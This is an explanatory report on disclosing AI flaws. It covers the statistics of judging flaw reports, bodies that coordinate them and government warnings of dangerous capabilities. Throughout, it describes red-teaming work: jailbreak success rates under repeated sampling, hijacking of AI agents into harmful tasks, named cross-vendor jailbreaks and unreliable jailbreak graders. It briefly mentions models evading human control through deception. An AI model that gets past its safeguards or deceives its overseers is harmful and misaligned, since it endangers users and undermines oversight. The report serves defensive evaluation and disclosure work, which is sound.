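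Their advice favors the pharmacist, but her case is still close. If HomeHelp's true error rate were exactly 5%, 50 questions would produce six or more wrong answers about 3.8% of the time. A panel that accepts a 5% risk of wrongly upholding such a report would side with her, but one that accepts only 2.5% would not. There is no statistical way to decide which risk is right, so whoever judges flaw reports should choose a method and a threshold before seeing the data.

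Asking more questions would be easier. If the rate stayed at 12%, 100 questions would put both the Wilson and exact intervals above 5%. With 60 wrong answers in 500, all three methods agree. The pharmacist should choose the number of questions in advance, because someone who keeps asking until the result looks bad enough may just be stopping after an unlucky run.

### What repeated tries do

A rare failure becomes likely if people try often enough. If each try independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% failure rate, 100 tries produce at least one failure about 63% of the time. Reporters should say how many times they tried, because a bad answer on the first try and one on the hundredth could look identical in a screenshot. One failure in 100 tries suggests a true failure rate between about 0.2% and 5.4%, by the Wilson method.

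Researchers sometimes compare success rates without accounting for the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The researchers had generated 392 answers per request with the first method and picked the most promising, but only one with the second. Even if each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore don't show which method works better.

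Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a setting that makes answers unusually random. For 83% of the requests, their automatic grader counted at least one answer as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, though it used a different grader.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and an average across several tasks can mislead. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether attackers could trick an AI agent into five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. The average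 reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder to trigger than others. A report should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of failure, especially since stealing a user's files is more serious than sending a harmless email.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts a report that an outsider's text can hijack a user's agent only if the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify a number of tries. Six successes in 10 would give a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 31% to 83%, so the true rate could still be well below 50%. In 20 tries, a reporter would need at least 15 successes to get the whole interval above 50%.

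*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this threshold is far too high because a flaw that works in only one scenario can do substantial damage. The objection is stronger when an attack can be repeated, since one that works 10% of the time would succeed about 100 times if tried once against each of 1,000 users' agents. A high threshold does make reports easy to check, because an engineer who tries five times has a 97% chance of seeing a failure that occurs half the time. For rarer but serious failures, OpenAI could ask reporters for more tries instead of a higher failure rate.

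### What a clean retest proves

Suppose HomeHelp changes its chatbot, asks 100 new dose questions and gets no wrong answers. The true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 answers would all be right about 5% of the time (0.97^100). As a rule of thumb, if n tries produce no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. The Wilson method gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7% for 100 tries, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The usual error bars don't work here because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, they shrink to nothing when there are no failures, which wrongly implies that the true rate is exactly zero.

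A retest can show that a model has improved without showing that it is good enough. Suppose HomeHelp asked only 50 questions and got no wrong answers. If the error rate were still 12%, the chance of that result would be about 0.2%. But a rate of almost 6% would still be plausible, and HomeHelp promised less than 5%. It would need 59 correct answers in a row to support that promise. A promise that something will never happen is even harder to check, since 10,000 tries without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of three in 10,000.

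These calculations also hold only if future questions resemble those in the retest, but attackers adapt to the system they are targeting. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for one of Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one, so a retest using only existing attacks would have missed most of the danger.

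### Which questions count?

A confidence interval allows for luck in drawing a sample but can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. If the pharmacist wrote all 50 questions about spoons because she knew the chatbot struggled with them, her 12% error rate would apply only to spoon questions. Suppose a tenth of parents' dose questions involve spoons, and HomeHelp gets 1% of the others wrong. Its overall error rate would be about 2%, well below the promised 5%. The flaw would still be worth fixing for parents who measure medicine in spoons, but her result wouldn't show that HomeHelp had broken its promise.

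Her questions also have to be covered by the promise and have a right answer. If a dose depends on a child's weight and she doesn't give the weight, HomeHelp can fairly dispute her verdict on the answer. Published tests of AI models have similar problems. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests they had reused, which the earlier study had presented as violations of AI companies' policies. One only asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly comply, and the other seven were borderline. A high "success" rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

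Repeating questions can also make evidence look stronger than it is. The pharmacist could collect 500 answers by asking her 50 questions ten times each. If the chatbot gets the same six questions wrong every time, she will have 60 wrong answers in 500 and an apparently conclusive interval of 9.4% to 15.1%. But she will have tested only 50 different questions, so the correct interval is still 5.6% to 23.8%.

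Real answers usually fall between identical and independent. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of related questions, the standard correction for this also failed with small samples, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups of questions was reliable. Most reporters would do better to write more questions than to repeat the same ones, but repeats are still the right evidence for a claim about a single question, such as the pharmacist's original report about fever syrup.

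### Mistakes by automatic graders

The pharmacist can check 50 doses against the labels herself, but researchers with thousands of answers usually have another AI model grade them. Graders miss some failures and flag some good answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this changes the result:

measured rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of good answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

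In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and a grader judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the grader reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it raises more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to check graders separately on each system they compare.

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose HomeHelp's true error rate is 4%, and a grader flags 90% of wrong doses but also 9% of correct ones. The measured error rate would be 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.96, or about 12%. Although the grader would be right about 91% of the time, HomeHelp would appear to exceed its promised error rate when it had not.

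Graders used in safety research can be much worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested several on 596 answers that people had labeled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. Three general chat models raised about as many false alarms or fewer, but one caught only 6% of the harmful answers while another caught 65%. Switching from one of these two models to the other could therefore raise the jailbreak success rate that researchers report roughly tenfold.

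*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four automatic graders were, on average, only slightly better than a coin toss when checked against 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models. The graders would do better on ordinary output, which includes clear refusals that are easy to grade. Most of these were missing from the study because people labeled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. But researchers count flagged answers as successes, so the finding is still a serious problem for published success rates.

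Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers, even if the model never fails. Both papers recommend having people check a sample of the answers and multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flags that turn out to be correct. This corrects the rate for false alarms but not for failures the grader missed, so people should also check some of the answers it passed.

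### Models that change before anyone checks

If HomeHelp's engineers try the pharmacist's questions two weeks later and get no wrong answers, they may be using a different model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this the "versioning problem" of closed models. Developers may also change other components, such as filters. Anyone with enough computing power can avoid the problem by running a fixed version of an open-weight model.

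A model's outputs can change abruptly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes an 18-month study in which GPT models repeatedly predicted the same electrical property of materials. After a change to OpenAI's service on November 20, 2024, one model's average error shifted sharply within a day.

Models can also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight hosted model variants in its main comparison went offline on July 15, 2026, a month after its authors tested them. The paper recommends treating the saved answers as the main evidence and dating every measurement.

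The most systematic evidence comes from software engineering. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and appeared to come with usable code and data. They could run only five of these studies, and repeated each up to 30 times within a budget of $500 per study. They fully reproduced none of the five and partly reproduced two.

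One of the original studies reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 new runs, the average was never above 56%. The original study didn't specify the exact version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to that choice. In another study, one measure of accuracy varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs with the same settings.

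Missing files and faulty code were at least as common a problem as changing models, and withdrawn models affected five of the 18 papers. None of the papers was a flaw report, but ten didn't specify the exact model version in their code, and members of the public reporting a flaw are unlikely to be more careful than professional researchers.

Hidden settings, like the filter setting at DEF CON, cause similar problems even when the model stays the same. The pharmacist can't see HomeHelp's hidden instructions or tell whether the phone app and the website use the same ones.

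### What each side has to supply

A reporter can preserve what happened, but only the developer can see what was running and how people normally use it.

| Question | What the reporter should record | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system? | Product, visible version, app or website, country, date and time | Exact model version, hidden instructions, filters and later changes |
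| What happened? | Every prompt and answer, including the correct ones and earlier messages in the chat | Logs that confirm the conversations |
| Was the sample fair? | How they chose the questions, how many they planned and how often they repeated each one | How often real users ask such questions |
| Were the answers wrong? | The grading rule, who or what graded, and the results of any checks by people | The developer's own test results and the grader's error rates |
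| Is the flaw still there? | The questions in a form that someone can rerun | Access to the old version, and results from old and new versions |

The correct answers matter as much as the wrong ones. The pharmacist has no automatic log like the one at DEF CON, so HomeHelp may reasonably ask whether she left any answers out. It can check the chats she identifies, but it will need her permission to look for others.

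Ideally, the developer should keep the old version running internally until it has dealt with the reports about that version. Engineers could then put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day. If only the old one fails, the pharmacist was right and the update helped. If neither fails, HomeHelp has more reason to doubt her report, provided it asked enough questions and used the same hidden settings. If a developer has deleted both the old version and the logs, the reporter's saved answers are the best evidence left, and the developer can't fairly reject the report just because it couldn't reproduce the flaw.

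## Who should receive a flaw that affects many developers?

The obvious place to report a flaw is the company whose chatbot showed it, but other companies' models may have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable". AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues several times where to report flaws that affected more than one developer.

Some flaws affect several companies because they use the same model. If a tutoring app and a bank's help desk both send their questions to one developer's model, a fix by that developer may reach both, but a bank that runs its own modified copy will need its own fix. Other flaws appear in models that companies trained separately, because the training data or architectures were similar, and each developer then has to fix its own model.

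In April 2025, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* warned of especially widespread flaws. According to Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot*, nearly identical prompts worked on ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI and Mistral AI, each from a different company.

If the person who found these jailbreaks had told only OpenAI, the other seven companies would have had no warning. If OpenAI had then announced a fix, attackers could have tried the same jailbreaks on the other companies' models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who find a problem in one system aren't checking whether other vendors' systems have it too.

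Telling everyone is risky too. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a report, telling eight companies would carry about an 8% risk of a leak, and telling 100 about a 63% risk (1 − 0.99^100). A vague warning would be safer but might not be much use. CSET's *Securing AI* argued in 2022 that defenders can often find a weakness in ordinary software without attacking it, but that this seems less true of machine learning. Each recipient may therefore need the prompt that triggers the flaw, which is what everyone is trying to keep secret.

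Waiting doesn't remove the danger, because someone else may find the flaw. Several people found the 2023 ChatGPT attack by accident before Nasr's team reported it to OpenAI.

### The Disclosure Coordination Center

Longpre and Appel propose a central organization, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to take over the job of notifying people. A reporter would send it one standard report, and it would pass the report on to everyone affected. The recipients could respond in different ways:

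- Data providers could correct or withdraw faulty training data.
- System developers could retrain a model or change its filters.
- Model hubs and hosting services, where people download or run models, could replace a file or attach a warning.
- App developers could switch off a feature or add a filter of their own.
- Platforms that distribute models could alert their customers.
- Government agencies could warn hospitals, utilities and other important users.
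- The public could avoid the affected product or check its answers more carefully, but would hear only after a delay.

Finding all these recipients would be difficult. As Longpre and Appel point out, companies often build models into their products without the public knowing, so nobody has a full list of which companies use which models.

For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the embargo and handle requests for more time. One of the April 2025 jailbreaks might have gone through it like this:

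1. A researcher gets the jailbreak to work on one chatbot and reports it to the Center.
2. The Center's staff try the prompt on other services and find that it works on seven more. If they only forwarded the report, they would notify one company.
3. They send the working prompt to all eight developers on the same day and set an embargo of 45 days.
4. After two weeks, five developers have a fix. The Center now tells companies that run their own copies of the affected models, so that they can add filters.
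5. On day 40, two developers ask for another month. The eighth has never replied.

If the Center agrees to the extension for everyone, users of all eight services won't know about the flaw for another month. If it publishes the full report, it exposes users of the three services that still have the flaw. It could announce on day 45 that the jailbreak exists and name the companies that have fixed it, but withhold the prompt. It might give the two slow developers their extra month in return for evidence of progress, but the third shouldn't be able to prolong the embargo by not replying.

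Secrecy would make little sense for many other flaws. Suppose HomeHelp's confusion of teaspoons with tablespoons came from a model that 30 other health apps also used. Knowing this would give an attacker almost nothing, but it would let parents protect themselves by checking the label on the bottle. The Center should tell the public about such a flaw as soon as it confirms the problem, even if the companies would rather have a fix ready first.

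The Center would also improve accountability. Stanford HAI describes it as a kind of public clearinghouse for information on known flaws and what developers are doing about them. In April 2025, the Center's proposers were discussing a pilot with possible partners.

### CERT/CC's experience with AI

CERT/CC already coordinates repairs across many software vendors. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

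In 2023 its parent institute added a team that responds to threats and security incidents involving AI and leads research on how to handle them, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team started work in August and was fully operational by October. The team concentrates on AI systems that matter to defense and national security organizations.

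McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's early lessons in May 2024. They concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", that they occur throughout a system and not only in the model, and that security teams should adapt their existing processes instead of starting over. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and the tools for finding vulnerabilities weren't good enough. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

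These lessons support using CERT/CC for AI security flaws, but they come from a team that looks for security problems. The team counts software holes, attacks on machine learning and combinations of the two as vulnerabilities. Its experience is much weaker evidence about how to coordinate reports of other flaws, such as biased hiring or wrong medicine doses.

CERT/CC accepts reports of jailbreaks, which the CVE Program's rules mostly exclude. Its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) covered a jailbreak called "Time Bandit", which used questions about a period in history. The note, written by Christopher Cullen, includes a statement from OpenAI thanking the reporter, Dave Kuszmar, for disclosing the problem. The April jailbreaks were harder to handle because they involved eight companies instead of one. CERT/CC can contact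 all of them and publish a warning, but it can't order any of them to change a model.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers also have a private channel for warning one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

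- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons

Frontier Model Forum members may use what they learn under their agreement only for listed safety and security purposes. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), these include improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. The Forum kept the agreement narrow so that the people working on a problem would get information they could use. The agreement focuses on the most serious risks, so it does not cover bias or ordinary bad advice.

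The Forum has disclosed little about how members use the agreement. Before they signed it, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle risky questions about biology and cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*.

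In May 2026 the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". But none of the three public updates listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives the number of flaws that members shared or fixed. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

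The Forum's channel did not cover all the developers affected by the April 2025 jailbreaks. Five of the eight services belonged to Forum members, but DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI, which makes Grok, were not members. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, which could extend its coverage. An independent researcher would still have to report the flaw to a member and hope that the member passed it on.

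Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, nevertheless urged the US Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective. He has an obvious interest in this, but trust does matter, because companies can choose to say nothing. His argument is stronger for flaws that members find than for flaws that outsiders find, since the Forum's channel doesn't include outsiders.

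### The 2026 clearinghouse proposal

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for a new organization from the perspective of people outside the AI developers. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automatic reply.

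They are most worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A jailbreak can be universal within one model without transferring to others. If it did transfer, attackers could try it on many services for many kinds of harmful requests.

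Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to improve their own reporting channels immediately, make fuller use of the Forum's agreement, and publish how much they use it. In the medium term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each report against a common standard. Outside specialists would help judge dangerous outputs. For example, a biologist might check whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

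The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could also share ways to fix the problem, including datasets for training filters. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help reporters publish their work under their own names and pay them bounties funded by participating developers. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occurred in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

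The main addition to the 2025 design is a common scale for grading flaws. At present, one developer might put a jailbreak in its top category while another considers it minor, and each developer has a reason to play down flaws in its own model. A grade from someone other than the developer would also help the clearinghouse decide which embargo requests to take seriously. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

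The 2025 Center would take many more kinds of flaw and notify many more kinds of organization. The two existing channels differ from both proposals:

| | CERT/CC | Frontier Model Forum | Disclosure Coordination Center | 2026 clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Working since 1988, with an AI team since 2023 | Agreement signed in March 2025 | Proposed | Proposed |
| What it covers | Security vulnerabilities, including some jailbreaks | Serious weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Any flaw | Mainly jailbreaks |
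| Who can report | Anyone | Member companies | Anyone | Users and researchers who pass an identity check |
| Who hears first | Affected vendors | Other members | Developers, app makers, model hubs, agencies and others | Affected developers and governments |
| What the public learns | Published notes on vulnerabilities | General updates without figures | The flaw, after any embargo | The reporter's account and figures for each model |

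The narrower scope makes the clearinghouse easier to start. A few specialists could agree on how to grade instructions for making weapons, but grading those on the same scale as a biased hiring model and a wrong medicine dose would be much harder. However, the pharmacist who found HomeHelp's mistake would have no new place to report it.

### Would attackers target it?

An organization that collected working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and warn that people could also abuse a system for distributing reports if it lacked proper access controls. For example, someone might pose as a small app developer to receive reports of unfixed flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose checking the identity of reporters, but a clearinghouse would need to check recipients at least as carefully.

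One way to reduce this risk is to store nothing centrally, as FLARE-AI does. Some risk remains because each recipient still has a copy. A coordinator without records also couldn't do much of its job, such as following up with developers that hadn't replied.

A center could make its records less dangerous by storing only the affected models, the dates and each developer's progress, leaving the prompts with the reporter and encrypting any copies it sent out. A thief would then learn which companies had unfixed flaws but not how to exploit them. Staff would still need the prompts briefly for testing and grading, and the clearinghouse's shared datasets for training filters would need much stronger protection. Software coordinators have operated with a similar risk for decades.

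### Would rivals cooperate?

A developer that learns about a flaw has little commercial reason to help its competitors fix it. Both proposed organizations reduce this problem by taking outsiders' reports directly, so no company has to warn its rivals. They do less about flaws that developers find in their own models, because sharing those is still voluntary, whether through the Forum or otherwise.

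The law can discourage even companies that want to share. The Forum warns that members will hold back if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, or triggers a duty to file an official report. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information given to the government could become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies sometimes don't respond to outside reports because they fear liability, since a record that they knew of a risk could later help someone prove negligence.

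A clearinghouse would create such a record and date it. That might discourage some developers from taking part, but it would also make ignoring a report riskier. Confidentiality terms in bounty programs are another obstacle, because they may prevent a researcher from reporting the same jailbreak to a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an explicit exception for flaws that affect several developers.

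Published statistics could put pressure on companies that were slow to cooperate, but the number of reports would be a misleading measure. A safer model could receive more reports than a less safe one because more people test it. Comparing how long developers take to fix flaws would be fairer, provided the clearinghouse decided when a flaw was fixed. Otherwise a developer could block the reported prompt and claim a quick fix without correcting the underlying weakness.

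### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own chatbot can update it for every user at once, but it can't do that with an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. Old copies and modified versions will stay in use even if a model hub replaces the file and warns people, so an embargo on disclosing the flaw would never end if it lasted until everyone had updated.

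Attackers barely need a jailbreak for some of these models. Meserole describes how people can train a new model on the outputs of a more powerful one, which transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. If they release the new model openly, attackers can use those abilities without getting past any refusals, so keeping a jailbreak secret offers no protection.

The embargo can still protect hosted services that share the flaw. It would make sense to end the embargo on a fixed date based on how quickly those services can respond, and to give companies that run open-weight models enough notice to add filters. For a flaw with no use to an attacker, such as the teaspoon mistake, early publication is the best way to reach people whose copies of the model nobody can trace.

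### Who would pay for it and run it?

If developers funded the bounties, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, the companies whose models have the flaws would bear the cost. But if developers also paid for the staff, they could threaten to withdraw when a severity grade or a table of repair times embarrassed them. The appeals panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure has the same problem. Fixing contributions for several years would weaken the threat, especially if developers had no vote on individual grades.

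Government funding would raise different suspicions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, might not trust an organization that told US agencies about its unfixed flaws, and American companies would object to one that told Chinese agencies. An intelligence service might also rather use a jailbreak than see it fixed. The clearinghouse would therefore need published rules on which governments hear about which flaws and what they may do with the information. Longpre and colleagues say only that a central body must be governed so that competing interests keep trusting it.

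Expanding CERT/CC's role would avoid some of this work because CERT/CC already has a reporting platform, contacts at many companies and a link to FLARE-AI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a first step toward their clearinghouse. With more specialists and an agreed severity scale, it could probably handle dangerous jailbreaks, but flaws outside security would still need coordinators with different expertise.

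## When should developers warn governments of dangerous capabilities?

A clearinghouse for flaws is useful because somebody can usually correct the model, but sometimes a dangerous model is working as built and there is nothing to correct. Suppose a developer trains a model to find bugs in software, and it proves able to break into the computers that run power stations. The developer can restrict who uses it, but the utilities whose computers are at risk and the agencies that help protect them need a warning most. They need it even if the developer never releases the model, because another company may train a similar one within a year.

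Researchers call this a dual-use capability because it may also serve defense. The utilities could use the same model to find their own weak points and repair them first.

A jailbreak can involve both a flaw and a dangerous capability. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen, the developer can block the trick, but the model is still capable of giving the explanation. The developer needs a report of the trick, but public health officials may also need to know that the model has this capability.

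### The 2024 early-warning proposal

Joe O'Brien and five co-authors interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks, then proposed a warning system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They took their definition of dual-use capabilities from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception.

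Under the proposal, a warning would travel like this:

1. A "finder" discovers the capability. The finder may work for the developer, for a testing company under contract or for a government, or may be an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report, and anyone else could.
3. The coordinator's staff triage the report and decide which kind of threat it concerns.
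4. They pass it to a working group for that threat, led by an agency that knows the subject. The Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons, for example.
5. The working group checks the finding and plans a response. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the President and the National Security Council take over.
6. "Defenders" act before the news gets out. The developer might pause the model or guard it better against theft, while agencies might ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' requests more carefully.

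O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined model that can attack critical infrastructure. Its developer notices this ability halfway through training and tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Over the following months, agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in several industries and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile country trains a similar model and uses it against American infrastructure, but achieves very little.

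The story is optimistic about how fast utilities make repairs, but it shows why a warning can be more useful than a ban on one model. The year's delay helps only if defenders use it well.

From coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), O'Brien and colleagues kept private reporting, a coordinator and a delay before publication, but the rest had to change:

| | CVD | Dual-use capability disclosure |
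|---|---|---|
| What the finder reports | A weakness in a product | Something a model can do |
| Who hears first | The vendor, sometimes through a coordinator | The coordinator, and the developer if an outsider found it |
| Who has to act | The vendor, then customers who install the fix | Agencies, AI companies and whoever runs the systems at risk |
| What reduces the danger | A patch | Limits on access, and better defenses elsewhere |
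| When the public hears | After time for a fix | After defenders have had as long as possible |

O'Brien and colleagues also borrowed a triage method, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which CISA uses for software. It sorts problems by what the recipient should do, from "Track" to "Act", whereas a severity score leaves an agency to work out its own response. They prefer it to the better-known CVSS score, which measures technical severity and may not reveal how widespread a problem is.

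Delay helps only while attackers are unaware of the capability or can't get a model that has it. The delay can end if thieves copy the model or a rival developer releases an equally capable one for anyone to download.

### What should trigger a report?

Many of the experts independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Nobody has said how large a "serious risk" must be, so a company that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that fears legal trouble for reporting may decide that a borderline result doesn't count. Labels such as "high" can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues note that one official might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more.

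In a shorter memo to Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, three of them (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposed a partial way around this. They would tie the duty to report to the amount of computation used to train a model instead of to a worrying test result. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, would have to report every dual-use test they ran and its results, their safety measures and the computing power they used. The reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competitor.

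A company can tell in advance whether this rule applies to it, but the rule is based on how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected Congress might have to lower the threshold to 10^25 if models trained with less computing gained the same abilities, or raise it to 10^27 if models of that size turned out to be safe enough. A specialized tool for designing proteins could fall below any of these thresholds and still help someone design a pathogen.

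The memo would make the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, the coordinator. BIS was already receiving reports under the executive order and knew the chip industry. The new office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Five companies reporting quarterly on five capabilities would account for the first 100, and whistleblowers and outside researchers could add many more. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle a little over one a week, which is enough time to sort and forward them, but the working groups would have to do the testing.

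BIS is a regulator, so companies may hesitate to report dangerous capabilities to an office housed there. O'Brien and colleagues also considered the US AI Safety Institute, which had more relevant expertise and no power to penalize companies; CISA, which already shared cyber threat information with other agencies and companies; and the Department of Energy, which has classified laboratories.

A warning may come too late if developers wait until a model has a dangerous capability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) that developers report the component skills first. It defines a precursory capability as one that the dangerous action requires. For hacking, a series of such skills might run from understanding unfamiliar code to finding bugs, writing a program that exploits them, and finally doing all of this unaided. Developers would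 report each skill to government AI safety institutes as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another and guard the information more closely as the skills approached the dangerous capability.

Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted worried that small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any one of them triggering a warning. Apollo Research's answer is to warn governments as models acquire the skills that a dangerous capability requires. The earliest warnings would give an agency little information, since every good coding model has early skills such as understanding unfamiliar code. An agency would learn more from a regular table of scores on the early skills, with urgent reports reserved for the last one or two. It is also hard to be sure that a skill is necessary, since a model might reach the same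 result another way.

None of these proposals sets an exact deadline. O'Brien and colleagues want one, and note that US law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major cyber incident. A company can usually tell within 72 hours that someone has broken in, but it may need weeks to confirm a surprising test result. For dangerous capabilities, a short notice within days, followed by a full report before release, would work better than a single deadline for all reports.

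### The US reporting duty and its end

The United States had part of such a system for about 15 months. Executive Order 14110 required companies working on the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished models, and the results of their safety tests. The government relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defense industry. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that it could support a complicated, permanent reporting requirement. They also found that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which received the reports, was poorly placed to share them widely with other agencies.

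In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have put the reporting on a quarterly schedule. Companies would have declared whether they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or acquire a very large computing cluster, within the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended both the duty under the order and the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out.

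Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned in a June 2024 memo that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty or that a court might strike it down. As a fallback, they suggested contracts in which agencies would promise to keep companies' information secure and not use it in antitrust cases.

The arrangements that followed were voluntary. The AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and companies continued to work with it. Developers had duties under state and EU laws, but otherwise they could now decide for themselves whether to tell the federal government about a dangerous capability they found.

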